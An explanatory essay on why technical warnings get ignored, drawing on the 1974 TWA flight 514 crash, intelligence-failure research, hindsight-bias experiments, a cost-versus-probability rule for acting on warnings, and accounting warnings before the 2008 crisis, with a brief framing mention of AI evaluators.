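# Why technical warnings from low-profile bodies get ignored, and what that means for AI oversight

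## What counts as an ignored warning, and how to judge one fairly

A technical warning is a written statement, by people with specialist knowledge, that a specific danger exists or is growing. Safety engineers, disease monitors and accounting standards staff write these warnings as part of their ordinary work. They usually have to send them to somebody else, because the people who spot a danger seldom control the decision that would remove it. Some warnings fail to change that decision, and a few of these become famous after the disaster they described. People in aviation, medicine and finance have long asked why some warnings change decisions and others don't. The question is newer in AI, where test teams and outside evaluators write findings about models that other people decide whether to release.

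One air crash shows most of the difficulty of judging an ignored warning fairly. On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 was heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong wind. According to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes, the controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were level at 7,000 feet and 44 nautical miles out, and gave them no altitude limit. The captain took this to mean that they could go straight down to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. He noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for a neighbouring route, but after discussing it with the crew he decided that it did not apply to them. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, about 25 miles from Dulles, and all 92 people aboard died.

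About six weeks earlier, another crew had misread the same approach in the same way and landed safely. The NTSB did not name their airline, but *Boeing 727-231*, a later account by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control and writes its rules, identifies it as United. United warned its own pilots that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, but no channel carried that warning to other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how that gap led to the confidential reporting system NASA has run since 1976.

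The FAA, which wrote the rules, had received warnings before United's notice. In 1967 the US Air Force questioned the FAA's procedures on who was responsible for keeping an aircraft clear of the ground during an approach. The FAA promised to make controllers include altitude information, but the revised manual still let them issue some clearances without it. In July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA about clearances that gave no altitude, and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem. That December it sent controllers an internal notice telling them to guard against misinterpretation, but cancelled it less than six months later.

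A low-profile body is an organisation or team that produces technical findings but has little public visibility and no direct power over the decision at stake. Its employer may be famous. TWA was well known, but its staff who worried about approach clearances had no say over what controllers told pilots. The addressee is the person or body the warning is sent to, who may lack the power to act on it. United, for example, contacted the Dulles tower, which could at most change its own habits, whereas FAA headquarters could rewrite the controllers' manual.

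A workable definition of an ignored warning is one that left the decision in question substantially unchanged, whether it met silence, a polite reply or a half-measure. The FAA replied to the letters it received and did something after each one, but by this definition it still ignored TWA's letter. That does not show the FAA was foolish. The regulations made the pilot responsible for clearing the terrain, and the chart showed the correct heights. Half an hour before the crash, another airline's crew received a similar clearance, asked the controller for the minimum altitude, and landed safely under radar guidance. The NTSB named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause, attributed that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures, and listed the FAA's delay as a contributing factor.

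### From signal to decision

A system can lose most of its warnings without anyone in it being especially careless, because a warning has to get through eight steps before it changes anything. Someone must notice the danger, write it down and send it. Someone else must read it, understand it, believe it and give it to a person able to act, who must then act. If each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only 43% of warnings would get through (0.9⁸). Real steps are not independent, since people are more likely to both read and believe a warning from a sender they trust, so the figure is only an illustration.

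Nearly every step in reporting the approach-clearance problem was difficult. The United crew realised what they had done only because they reviewed the approach after landing. Witnesses told the NTSB that people did not report unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and United got its report through a programme, begun in January 1974, that promised anonymity.

United then asked several of its pilots to read the chart, all of them read it correctly, and the airline concluded that it had no need to make recommendations to the FAA. But a test this small could easily miss a serious problem. If one pilot in twenty misread the chart, five pilots picked at random would all read it correctly 77% of the time, and one in twenty would be a terrible error rate for an approach into hills. A pilot may also misread a chart in turbulence, just after learning that he is going to a different airport,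 that he would read correctly at a desk.

United did contact the Dulles tower. United's representative came away understanding that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 nautical miles and would watch the aircraft on radar when other duties allowed, but flight 514 got its clearance at 44 nautical miles. FAA witnesses testified after the crash that they had known of no potential misunderstanding about the phrase. Yet an FAA notice of December 1970 had reported "some pilot and controller misunderstanding" over a closely related instruction.

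By 1974 the FAA had adopted something very like the remedy. Its manual required controllers to hold back the clearance, or attach an altitude restriction, if terrain ruled out an unrestricted descent. That rule would have covered flight 514, but FAA witnesses testified that it did not bind the controller because the flight was not a "radar arrival", a term the manual did not define. The NTSB accepted that the wording allowed this reading but concluded that the controller should have handled the flight as a radar arrival anyway.

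### Why collections of ignored warnings mislead

Writers on this subject tend to start from a disaster and work back to the memo that predicted it. They find real failures that way, but they can't learn how recipients treat warnings in general. Suppose an office receives 500 warnings a year, 10 of them about real dangers. It acts on 50 warnings, including 8 of the real ones, and the other two dangers end in disaster. The office caught 80% of the real dangers, and 448 of the 450 warnings it set aside were false alarms, meaning the event they warned of didn't happen. But an author who started from the two disasters would find a dismissed warning behind each and might well conclude that the office doesn't listen to its experts.

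The same author also cannot say why some warnings were heeded and others ignored. If both neglected memos were long and hedged, that proves little until someone has read the eight that worked, which may have been just as long. Those eight are hard to find, because a warning heeded in time looks much like a false alarm from outside. If the FAA had closed the gap in 1970, there would have been no crash and no report on it, and TWA's letter might now seem like a quibble over wording.

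Erik Dahl, a scholar of intelligence failure, told START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, that most research on terrorism looks at attacks that succeeded. His book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* tries to correct this fault by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, where American commanders acted on their warning, and the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa with a foiled plot against New York City. Dahl also listed 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks on American targets.

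Comparing failures with successes led Dahl to a different explanation from the one in Roberta Wohlstetter's classic study of Pearl Harbor, which described true signals lost among many irrelevant ones. According to the CIA's *Constructing Cassandra*, a review that discusses Dahl's book, he argued that the problem was too little specific intelligence. In START's summary, precise tactical information and decision makers willing to listen distinguished the successes.

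Comparing pairs of cases also has problems. Admiral Nimitz was receptive to the warnings before Midway, but Pearl Harbor had happened six months earlier, so the two cases differ in more than the quality of the warning. Some of the 227 plots must have failed because the plotters were incompetent, with no warning involved. But a single post-mortem is weaker evidence than a pair. Dahl wrote in a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center that "hindsight can only illuminate opportunities that were missed", and it cannot establish that taking them would have worked. That caution applies to the FAA's remark that the TWA crash might not have happened if United's notice had circulated more widely. This is possible, but the captain had already read the 3,400-foot figure on his own chart and explained it away, and a reminder from another airline would have had to overcome the same reasoning.

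Hindsight bias makes ignored warnings even harder to judge fairly, because a warning seems clearer than it was once one knows the outcome. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who devised the first experiments on the bias, credits Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor as an inspiration in his note *Hindsight bias*. Wohlstetter described how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that were buried in noise.

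Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) ran the experiment closest to this subject, a legal study titled *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge. The city's disaster preparedness commission had warned in a memorandum that ice and debris might catch under the bridge and dam the river, and had recommended that the city consider keeping an operator on duty through the winter. An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood $1,000,000, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Some participants acted as a planning committee and decided whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood. They heard almost the same evidence and were told to judge the city by what it could have known beforehand.

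In the committee, 24% wanted to hire the operator. Among the jurors, who knew the outcome, 57% held the city liable for not having hired one. The judge warned half of the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how things might have turned out differently, but this made no measurable difference (56% against 58%). The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous sixty years and had never risen as high as the bridge, so the committee majority's decision to set aside the technical warning was defensible, even though most jurors called it negligent.

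The groups had only about 25 people each, and the jurors were students who decided alone. A trial also invites blame in a way that a committee meeting does not, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledged. The wider evidence for hindsight bias is more mixed than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 work. One, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two failed. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12. Those studies used short vignettes with neutral outcomes, so their results may not apply to juries or inquiries after a disaster, but the size of the bias is not settled.

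Revising a risk estimate after a disaster can be reasonable. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, treats an outcome as possible evidence of how likely it was all along, and criticises courts for handling such evidence haphazardly. Suppose an engineer thinks the yearly chance of a flood is either 2% or 20% and considers them equally likely, for an average of 11%. If a flood comes in the first winter, the higher figure becomes ten times as likely as the lower, and the engineer is right to raise the average to 18%. But the flood does not show that the city could have known beforehand which figure was right. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), hindsight does harm when people do not realise how much the event has taught them. The past then seems to hold no surprises, which leaves them overconfident about the future.

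The best evidence for judging a warning is evidence that would exist whatever happened afterwards. Documents dated before the event show what the addressee knew, provided one also reads the other documents that arrived that month. Paired cases include warnings that worked as well as those that were ignored. The records of safety bodies that log every warning they issue, with the reply, include false alarms but not warnings that nobody sent. Experimenters can hide the outcome or assign it at random, but the stakes are low and the participants are often student volunteers.

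### Seven questions

Hindsight has less grip on questions about how a warning travelled than on questions about how obvious the danger was. Seven of them fit any case:

1. Did the warning reach someone able to act?
2. Did it name an action and a date?
3. Who would bear the cost of acting?
4. Who had to prove their case, the people who saw a danger or the people who saw none?
5. Did the addressee owe an answer?
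6. Could the sender go over the addressee's head?
7. Had earlier alarms proved false?

TWA's letter of July 1970 does well on the first, since the FAA could change the manual, but less well on the second. TWA wanted pilots, controllers and inspectors to agree completely on what a pilot should do after a clearance without an altitude, which is more a goal than an action. The NTSB's account mentions no deadline in the letter or in the FAA's reply.

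The change would have added only a few words to each clearance, but controllers would have had to say them on busy radio frequencies, and the NTSB acknowledged that the FAA was concerned about congestion. The FAA would have taken on the extra work, while airlines and their passengers got most of the benefit. TWA also had to make the case for change, because the existing wording stayed in force while the FAA studied it. If the FAA had instead had to show that pilots understood the phrase before controllers went on using it, a survey of pilots might have been enough to show that they did not.

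A duty to respond is a rule that the recipient of a warning must, by a deadline, either act on it or give reasons for not acting. The FAA only promised a study. The NTSB's account mentions no rule requiring it to do more, and no appeal to a higher authority. The Air Force corresponded intermittently with the FAA for seven years. A sender can sometimes act without the recipient, and after the crash the Air Force ordered its own pilots to hold their last assigned altitude until they were established on the final approach course.

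The seventh question is harder to answer for this case, because nobody had forecast a crash on a particular day and been wrong. But each time a crew heard the phrase and landed safely, the danger looked a little smaller. To anyone watching from the Dulles tower in October 1974, the United flight looked like another safe landing.

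## Theories of why warnings fail, and when ignoring one is reasonable

Scholars have explained unheeded warnings in four main ways. Some blame the flood of other information, and some blame the warning itself or its sender. Others point to organisations getting used to danger, or to recipients who gain by waiting. These explanations call for different remedies, since filtering information better won't help when an official has read the warning but gains by delaying. The recipient may also have been right to ignore the warning, a possibility that books about disasters tend to skip.

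### Noise, and readers who wait to be sure

Roberta Wohlstetter's explanation of Pearl Harbor fits the United landing at Dulles well, since the one approach that mattered looked like all the others. *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) describes how signals of the attack got lost among others pointing to a Japanese move south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some signals, secrecy rules kept others from people who could have used them, and nobody at the centre had put them together.

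The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the book's foreword, said the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations", meaning a fixation on a few familiar threats. This explanation concerns the people who read warnings, while noise concerns the information they receive. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces a passage in which Schelling also describes people neglecting a danger because everyone assumes somebody else is handling it, and failing to rise to an occasion until they are sure it has come, which is usually too late.

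If noise is the main reason warnings fail, recipients should respond better to fewer, more specific warnings. Erik Dahl's comparison of foiled and successful attacks partly supports this, although he blamed a shortage of precise intelligence rather than an excess of vague intelligence. An officer with one precise report among thousands of vague ones has both problems. Cases where the recipient read and understood the warning but changed nothing count against the noise explanation. The FAA's 1970 reply to TWA seems to be one of these, since the letter had not been lost.

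The political scientist Richard Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that the worst failures mostly happen when leaders hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He thought no reorganisation would cure this, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms decay, and remedies create new problems. A US Senate committee traced the intelligence failure over Cyprus in 1974 partly to officials' habit of reading the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis. Before the October 1973 war in the Middle East, officials had made the opposite mistake, disregarding raw warning signs because the finished analysis played down the chance of war. A rule that cured either habit would have made the other worse. Officials also have too little time to read everything. As a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his job.

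The word "inevitable" in the article's subtitle is hard to test, because a lower rate of failure after a reform would not contradict it. Betts's claim that failures occur more often among the people who use intelligence than among those who produce it is easier to check. He still held this view, according to the CIA's *Enemies of Intelligence*, a review of one of his later books. He may be right, but inquiries probably overstate the difference, because they can find the document in which an official dismissed a warning but have no such record when an analyst never noticed the danger.

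### The message and the messenger

Betts's argument assumes that a usable warning existed. Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto doubted that one generally did. For *Warning about War* (2019), they studied how three governments, the UN, the EU and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe responded to warnings about four conflicts (Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014). They treat a warning as an attempt at persuasion, which can succeed in part. The recipient may pay more attention, or change their mind, without acting.

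*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* divides a warning's content into knowledge claims, relevance claims and action claims. Roughly, these are that something is likely to happen, that it matters to the reader, and that the reader should do a particular thing about it. TWA's letter about approach clearances was strong on knowledge claims and weak on action claims.

The Rwandan genocide is the standard example of a catastrophe that governments could see coming, so it is a demanding test for claims about hindsight bias. *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* re-examines the sources that earlier writers had cited as warnings of the genocide. Most contained no actual warning, and the evidence was more ambiguous than those writers had claimed. This weakens the usual account, in which governments had plenty of good warnings and lacked only the will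 to act. It does not show that a clearer warning would have moved governments that had little wish to intervene.

Meyer's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) turned the research into advice. Experts seldom come across warnings in their ordinary reading, but senior officials receive them constantly, usually with a request for money attached, and learn to look for the interest behind them. People whose warnings were heeded tended to have earned the recipient's trust in person and to have been right before. They understood the recipient's agenda, shared the same broad political outlook and were willing to risk their own careers. One of the most successful warnings the team found described the suffering a conflict would cause, along with the trouble it would cause evangelical Christians at home and the votes it might cost.

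Meyer recommends attaching actions to a warning, but cautions that a proposal the addressee considers politically impossible can damage the sender's credibility. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, go further and advise organisations that cannot offer credible prescriptions to concentrate on good reporting. So a sender who knows the danger better than the remedy may sensibly choose to issue a warning without an action or a date.

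The persuasion account has trouble separating the effect of a good warning from that of a willing listener. If warners who share the addressee's politics do better, it may be because they say what the addressee was ready to hear. Duck of Minerva's *Conflict prevention and early warnings* (2011) reports that Piers Robinson, who wrote *The CNN Effect*, made a related objection when the team discussed its early findings. He thought the project missed the systematic ties between political power and the media and campaigning organisations, and argued that journalists question a war only once leading politicians already disagree about it. Separating the two effects would require sending the same finding to similar addressees in different words or under different names, which rarely happens. The account's advice would work equally well for a persuasive expert who is wrong.

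### Organisations that get used to danger

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, the British sociologist Turner (1976) compared the public inquiries into three major disasters. He found rigid institutional beliefs, neglect of complaints from outsiders, and "decoy" problems that drew attention away from the real one. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) introduced the idea of disaster incubation. *Disaster Incubation* explains that this idea treats disasters as the product of how people think and how their organisations work over a long period. During that period, staff miss warning signs, misread them, or come to see them as normal, and safeguards go unbuilt or fall into disuse.

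Turner's theory explains why outsiders' warnings can fail even when nobody is overloaded or acting in bad faith: staff judge complaints using the same beliefs that the complaints contradict. But Turner worked backwards from disasters, and plenty of organisations with rigid beliefs and unanswered complaints never have one. The incubation period, in which warning signs build up before a disaster, also has no clear start, so an investigator can keep looking further back until they find a sign.

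The American sociologist Diane Vaughan described a more exact mechanism, the normalisation of deviance, in a 1996 book on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines it as the process by which departures from norms become ingrained in an organisation. A sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the machine runs again. When the fault reappears, the reviewers compare it with what the last review accepted, not with the original design as they should. If each review accepts a fault 10% worse than the one before, the accepted fault is more than twice as bad after eight reviews (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), though nobody has approved an increase of more than 10%.

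Each step toward accepting a fault can look sensible. A good result after a bad one suggests that the repair worked, a strange result seems unlikely to happen again, and a fault that turns up every time starts to look normal. Some of this is legitimate learning, because safe runs are evidence of safety, but they are weaker evidence than they feel. If a fault destroys the machine one time in ten, there is still a 12% chance of twenty safe runs in a row.

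This explanation is easier than most to test against dated documents. Vaughan's mechanism fits if the limit drifted and no document from the time records the change. It fits poorly if staff still knew the original limit and managers knowingly overrode it to save money or time.

### Addressees who gain by waiting

Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins wrote about managers of that kind in *Predictable Surprises* (2004). They define a predictable surprise as a disaster that catches an organisation out although its leaders had the information they needed to expect it. The problem usually grows slowly. Fixing it costs money now, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later, and leaders get little thanks for a disaster that doesn't happen. Often a small group also profits from leaving the problem alone and lobbies against fixing it. Bazerman and Watkins include psychological and organisational causes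 as well, but incentives are the part of their theory that researchers can most easily measure.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured how American voters responded to federal disaster spending in five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. For each of some 3,100 counties, they added up what the federal government had spent over the previous three years on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, controlling for nationwide effects in each election, disaster damage and the previous vote.

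Voters rewarded relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, and the estimate was slightly below zero. Yet each dollar of preparedness cut disaster damage by an estimated $7 in the next election cycle, and by about $15 over its life after allowing for interest and wear. The $7 figure is imprecise, with a range of about $1.60 to $13 based on its standard error, but even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

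Healy and Malhotra also examined why voters ignored preparedness spending. Voters ignored it even when a project began and ended within one presidential term, so the reason was probably not that the wrong president got the credit. They ignored large projects as well as small ones. Among relief payments, they rewarded only money that went directly to individuals. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending was paid that way, so we cannot tell from the data whether voters disregard prevention itself or any spending that doesn't go directly to individuals.

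The study concerns budgets and does not examine warnings to presidents, but California's levees connect the two subjects. In January 2005 the state's water department published a paper on flood danger, and experts at the time called the Central Valley's defences a "ticking time bomb". Large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds, and supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument. The engineering case had changed little since the 2005 paper. Concern then faded even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but probably not by enough to explain the drop.

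Limited evidence suggests that officials can make prevention popular. A federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for local preparedness work and involved businesses and community leaders. Relative to other counties, the vote in those counties shifted 1.9 points towards the Democrats between 1996 and 2000. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

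Incentives cannot explain every case, since the captain of flight 514 had the strongest possible reason to get the altitude right. People who issue warnings have incentives too. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* points out that a warning shifts some responsibility to its recipient, who may suspect that the sender mainly wants to avoid blame. A sender who is blamed for missed disasters but not for false alarms has reason to warn too often.

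### The rule for acting

Suppose a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss L, and the danger is real with probability p. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, which averages out at p × L. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, or

p > C/L.

The 10% threshold in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment came from this rule. A precaution that prevents only half the loss is justified only if the loss is twice as likely as it would need to be for a precaution that prevents all of it, which is one reason late warnings are less useful.

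The p in this rule is the chance that the danger is real once a warning has arrived, and it can be far lower than the warner's accuracy. Suppose a danger is present in 1% of situations (its base rate), and the warner catches 90% of real dangers but raises a false alarm in 5% of safe situations. In 10,000 situations, the warner flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Of those 585 warnings, 90 are true, so the chance of danger after a warning is about 15%.

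| Loss compared with cost of precaution | Act if p is above | Average cost of acting | Average cost of ignoring | Better choice at p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 20C | 5% | C | 3.1C | Act |
| L = 5C | 20% | C | 0.8C | Ignore |

An official would be right to ignore all 585 warnings in the second row, even though 90 disasters would follow, each of which a competent expert had warned about in a memo.

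If the warner caught every real danger, the share of its warnings that were correct would rise only from 15% to 17%, whereas halving its false alarms would raise it to 27%. The base rate matters even more. Where one situation in ten is dangerous, about two-thirds of the same warner's warnings would be correct. A specialist thinking of a high-risk plant and an official thinking of plants in general can therefore disagree about a warning even if they agree about the warner's competence.

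A second check can settle many of these cases. Suppose a checker with the same accuracy independently examines the 585 flagged situations. The checker confirms 81 of the 90 real dangers and about 25 of the 495 false alarms, so a confirmed warning has about a 77% chance of being real. That justifies acting in either row of the table. If the check finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%, and ignoring the warning is right in both rows. Compared with the best choice without it, the check saves about half of C per warning in either row, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. A cheap investigation is often the best reply to a warning, as long as it finishes before the danger arrives. A checker who uses the same data and assumptions as the warner adds much less, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes.

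The FAA told TWA that it was studying the problem. That could have been a reply of this kind if it had included a result and a date.

The simple rule also leaves out how false alarms change the way people treat the next warning. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, the Stanford risk analyst Paté-Cornell describes a smoke alarm so sensitive that people switch it off. She argues that an alert threshold should reflect how people respond to past true and false alerts, and how much they can do in the time a warning gives them. Researchers have measured the effect of false alarms in experiments and in the field, and a case in Betts's notes shows how it can work. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. None came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that he had lost the standing to argue with intelligence officers. The attack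 came in October. A correct warning can also look false if the attacker loses the advantage of surprise and calls off the plan.

Being right most of the time doesn't justify dismissing warnings either. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who supposedly denied every prediction of war between 1903 and 1950 and boasted of having been wrong only twice. At one forecast a year, he was right about 96% of the time. But two wars in that period also imply a yearly chance of war of about 4%, so the rule would have justified any effective precaution costing less than 4% of the loss.

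### Where the rule breaks down

The rule gives a good answer for society only if the person applying it faces society's costs and losses. Suppose a warning carries a 15% chance of danger and the loss would be 20 times the cost of the precaution, so society should act. An official who pays the whole cost from a departmental budget but would suffer only a tenth of the loss, or twice the cost of the precaution, has a threshold of 50%, so it is rational for that official to ignore the warning. Incentives can also lead to too much precaution. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may have pushed politicians to focus too much on airline security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because passengers can see it.

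The parties often also disagree about p, the probability of the loss. In 1990 Paté-Cornell gave NASA a study of the tiles that protected the space shuttle from heat, which put the chance that tile failure would destroy the shuttle at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. The estimate relied partly on technicians' finding that some tiles were poorly glued. NASA apparently thought this estimate too high, and its contractor counted tiles lost in flight instead. Only one had come off in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. A precaution costing 1/2,000 of the loss would be justified under the first estimate but not the second, so the decision could depend on what was counted. Two more tiles later came off, which brought the figure back to about 1 in 1,000.

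NASA raised the technicians' pay and used the map of critical tiles in Paté-Cornell's study to choose which ones to inspect, but the managers in Houston who set the maintenance procedures did not change them. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after debris hit its left wing. The next day NASA, which had lost its copy of the report, asked for another. However, this is Paté-Cornell's account of a dispute about her own work, and she notes that her study mostly left out the wing's reinforced leading edge, which the debris seems to have hit first.

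Someone who receives conflicting estimates of p can start by working out C/L. If every credible estimate falls on the same side of that ratio, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If they fall on both sides, further study may be worthwhile, but somebody has to decide what to do in the meantime. That decision depends on whether the people who see a danger or the people who see none must prove their case.

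Irreversible losses cause a different problem, because the rule works on averages and a ruined organisation has no later years in which to recover. For example, a company with $100 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of losing everything has an average loss of $1 million a year. Under the rule, it should refuse insurance that costs $1.2 million a year. But if it refuses, it has about a 40% chance of ruin over fifty years. Refusing is sensible only if the owner has many such companies or can bear to lose this one.

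Waiting also carries a risk when the loss is permanent. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, treats the analyst's problem as a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. If the precaution is easy to undo and the loss is not, acting early keeps both options open, so it can be right to act on a probability somewhat below C/L and reverse the decision if better evidence warrants it.

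Some people go further and treat a sufficiently terrible loss as infinite. Any probability above zero then justifies any precaution, so the rule no longer separates good warnings from bad ones. Precautions also carry dangers, such as the deaths a mass evacuation can cause. Betts and Gwertzman's *Terrorism Risks and 'Timeless Problems'* discusses the same trade-off in counter-terrorism, where reducing one risk sometimes raises another. An official who treated every imaginable catastrophe as an infinite loss would face infinite losses on both sides of many decisions, and would still have to ask which was more likely.

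## Accounting and financial warnings before Enron and the 2008 crisis

Most lenders start from a company's published accounts when they estimate how much they could lose by lending to it. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), an independent private body, writes the rules for those accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, enforces them for companies with publicly traded shares. The FASB hears about new financial products because companies ask it how to account for them, but it cannot inspect or punish companies.

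The FASB can require a company to recognize a debt, which adds it to the totals in the company's main financial statements, or only to disclose it in the notes, which leaves those totals unchanged. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and debts of $60 million, and runs a separate entity with assets of $50 million and debts of $48.5 million. If the company must consolidate the entity, which means adding it to its own balance sheet, its reported debts rise from 60% of its assets to about 72%. If it only has to disclose the entity's debts in a note, the reported figure stays at 60%, and readers must find the note and calculate the combined figure themselves.

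### A six-page reminder about risky mortgages

Robert Herz (2008), then chairman of the FASB, said in his speech *Lessons Learned, Relearned, and Relearned Again from the Credit Crisis* that the board's warning about risky mortgages came partly from junk email. In 2005 he and many colleagues were getting scores of messages a day offering home loans with no proof of income and very low starting rates. They asked the bank regulators whether lenders were really making such loans, and learned that there were a great many.

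In October 2005 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) published a draft note on six kinds of loan. *FASB Proposed FSP on Nontraditional Loan Products*, a post on the finance blog Calculated Risk (2005), reported that they included interest-only loans, loans with low introductory ("teaser") rates, and loans whose payments might not cover the interest, so that the debt grew. The FASB classed them all as concentrations of credit risk, meaning large exposures to borrowers who could all stop paying for the same reason. Companies already had to disclose such concentrations, so the draft only restated existing rules and had no start date.

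Industry groups feared that the note would make the loans look too risky, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *FASB Considers Guidance on Accounting Issues*. In the final version, FASB Staff Position SOP 94-6-1 of December 2005, the staff no longer classed every such loan as a concentration. Their new wording, quoted in the magazine CFO, was "Judgment is required". The objections may not have caused this change, and it made sense for a bank with a handful of these loans. But it also let a bank with thousands of them decide that it had nothing to report.

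The FASB staff were fairly blunt in their six-page note, "Terms of Loan Products That May Give Rise to a Concentration of Credit Risk". They named the risky features and wrote that low introductory rates could delay defaults and then lead to more of them. The note applied to any company, bank or not, that made, held, guaranteed or serviced these loans and published accounts under US rules. But it set no limit on lending and required no new figures on the balance sheet. Compliance Week covered it briefly, in the same item as FASB guidance on investment contracts and intangible assets.

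At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 18 September 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, FASB member Lawrence Smith said the board had seen no significant changes in companies' disclosures as a result (*Transparency in Accounting*, 2008). Herz, speaking the same day, thought companies had judged the risks too small or too unlikely to mention. The SEC had the power to press them, but it did not write to more than 25 large financial institutions asking for fuller disclosure of off-balance-sheet arrangements until December 2007, two years after the note.

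Bank regulators had more power than the FASB, but over fewer companies. On 29 December 2005, five federal agencies proposed guidance on many of the same loans in the Federal Register's *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Products* (2005). They asked lenders to manage the risks and protect borrowers, and their examiners could check that banks complied. The agencies took nine months to consider comments and revise the text. They published the final version, the Federal Register's *Interagency Guidance on Nontraditional Mortgage Product Risks* (2006), on 4 October 2006, after US house prices had peaked.

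According to Banker & Tradesman's *New Guidance Addresses Exotic Mortgage Risks*, the guidance covered banks, credit unions and their subsidiaries. Herz complained that many of the problem loans came from lenders the regulators did not oversee, such as the mortgage arms of house builders.

The guidance was also aimed at loans that let borrowers put off paying principal or interest, which most subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit records) did not. Sheila Bair (2007), who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the five agencies, told Congress that almost three-quarters of the subprime loans that went into mortgage securities in 2004 and 2005 had a starting rate that later jumped, typically by 3 percentage points within a year. On a 30-year loan of $200,000 that began at 7%, such a jump after two years would raise the monthly payment from about $1,330 to $1,740.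 The FASB's staff had mentioned loans of this kind and so described more of the danger than the bank regulators did, but only the regulators could make lenders change their behaviour.

### Why a note does less than a number

Donald Young, who had recently left the FASB, told the Senate Banking Committee that companies follow the rules on notes far less faithfully than the rules on the main statements. An experiment suggests that the people preparing accounts also take less care over notes. Clor-Proell and Maines (2014) asked corporate controllers and chief financial officers to estimate a liability that might not fall due. Those from public companies put more thought into the estimate, and reported a higher figure, when it would appear in the main statements than when it would appear in a note. Placement did not affect the effort or bias of managers from private companies, probably because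 they face less pressure from the stock market.

Companies usually put their more important and reliable figures in the main statements, which makes it hard to compare how investors treat those figures with how they treat figures in the notes. Jeremy Michels (2012) got round this by studying events that happen after a company's financial year ends but before it publishes its accounts. Under US rules, a company recognises a loss from such an event in the main statements if the loss reflects conditions that already existed at the year end, and otherwise only discloses it in the notes, so managers can't choose the treatment. In the published version, *Disclosure Versus Recognition*, recognised losses came to 0.37% of assets and disclosed losses to 0.53%, yet investors initially reacted more strongly to the recognised ones. The difference in returns remained statistically detectable until the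 third quarterly report after the event. Michels could not tell whether investors overlooked the notes or reasonably trusted them less.

Investors also seem slow to absorb changes in the wording of company reports. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) used the complete history of regular quarterly and annual reports by US companies to measure how much each company's text changed. Buying shares in companies whose reports changed little and betting against those whose reports changed a lot would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, beyond what the strategy's risk would explain. Changes in annual reports also predicted later earnings, profitability and bankruptcies. Share prices didn't react when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors had compared the texts.

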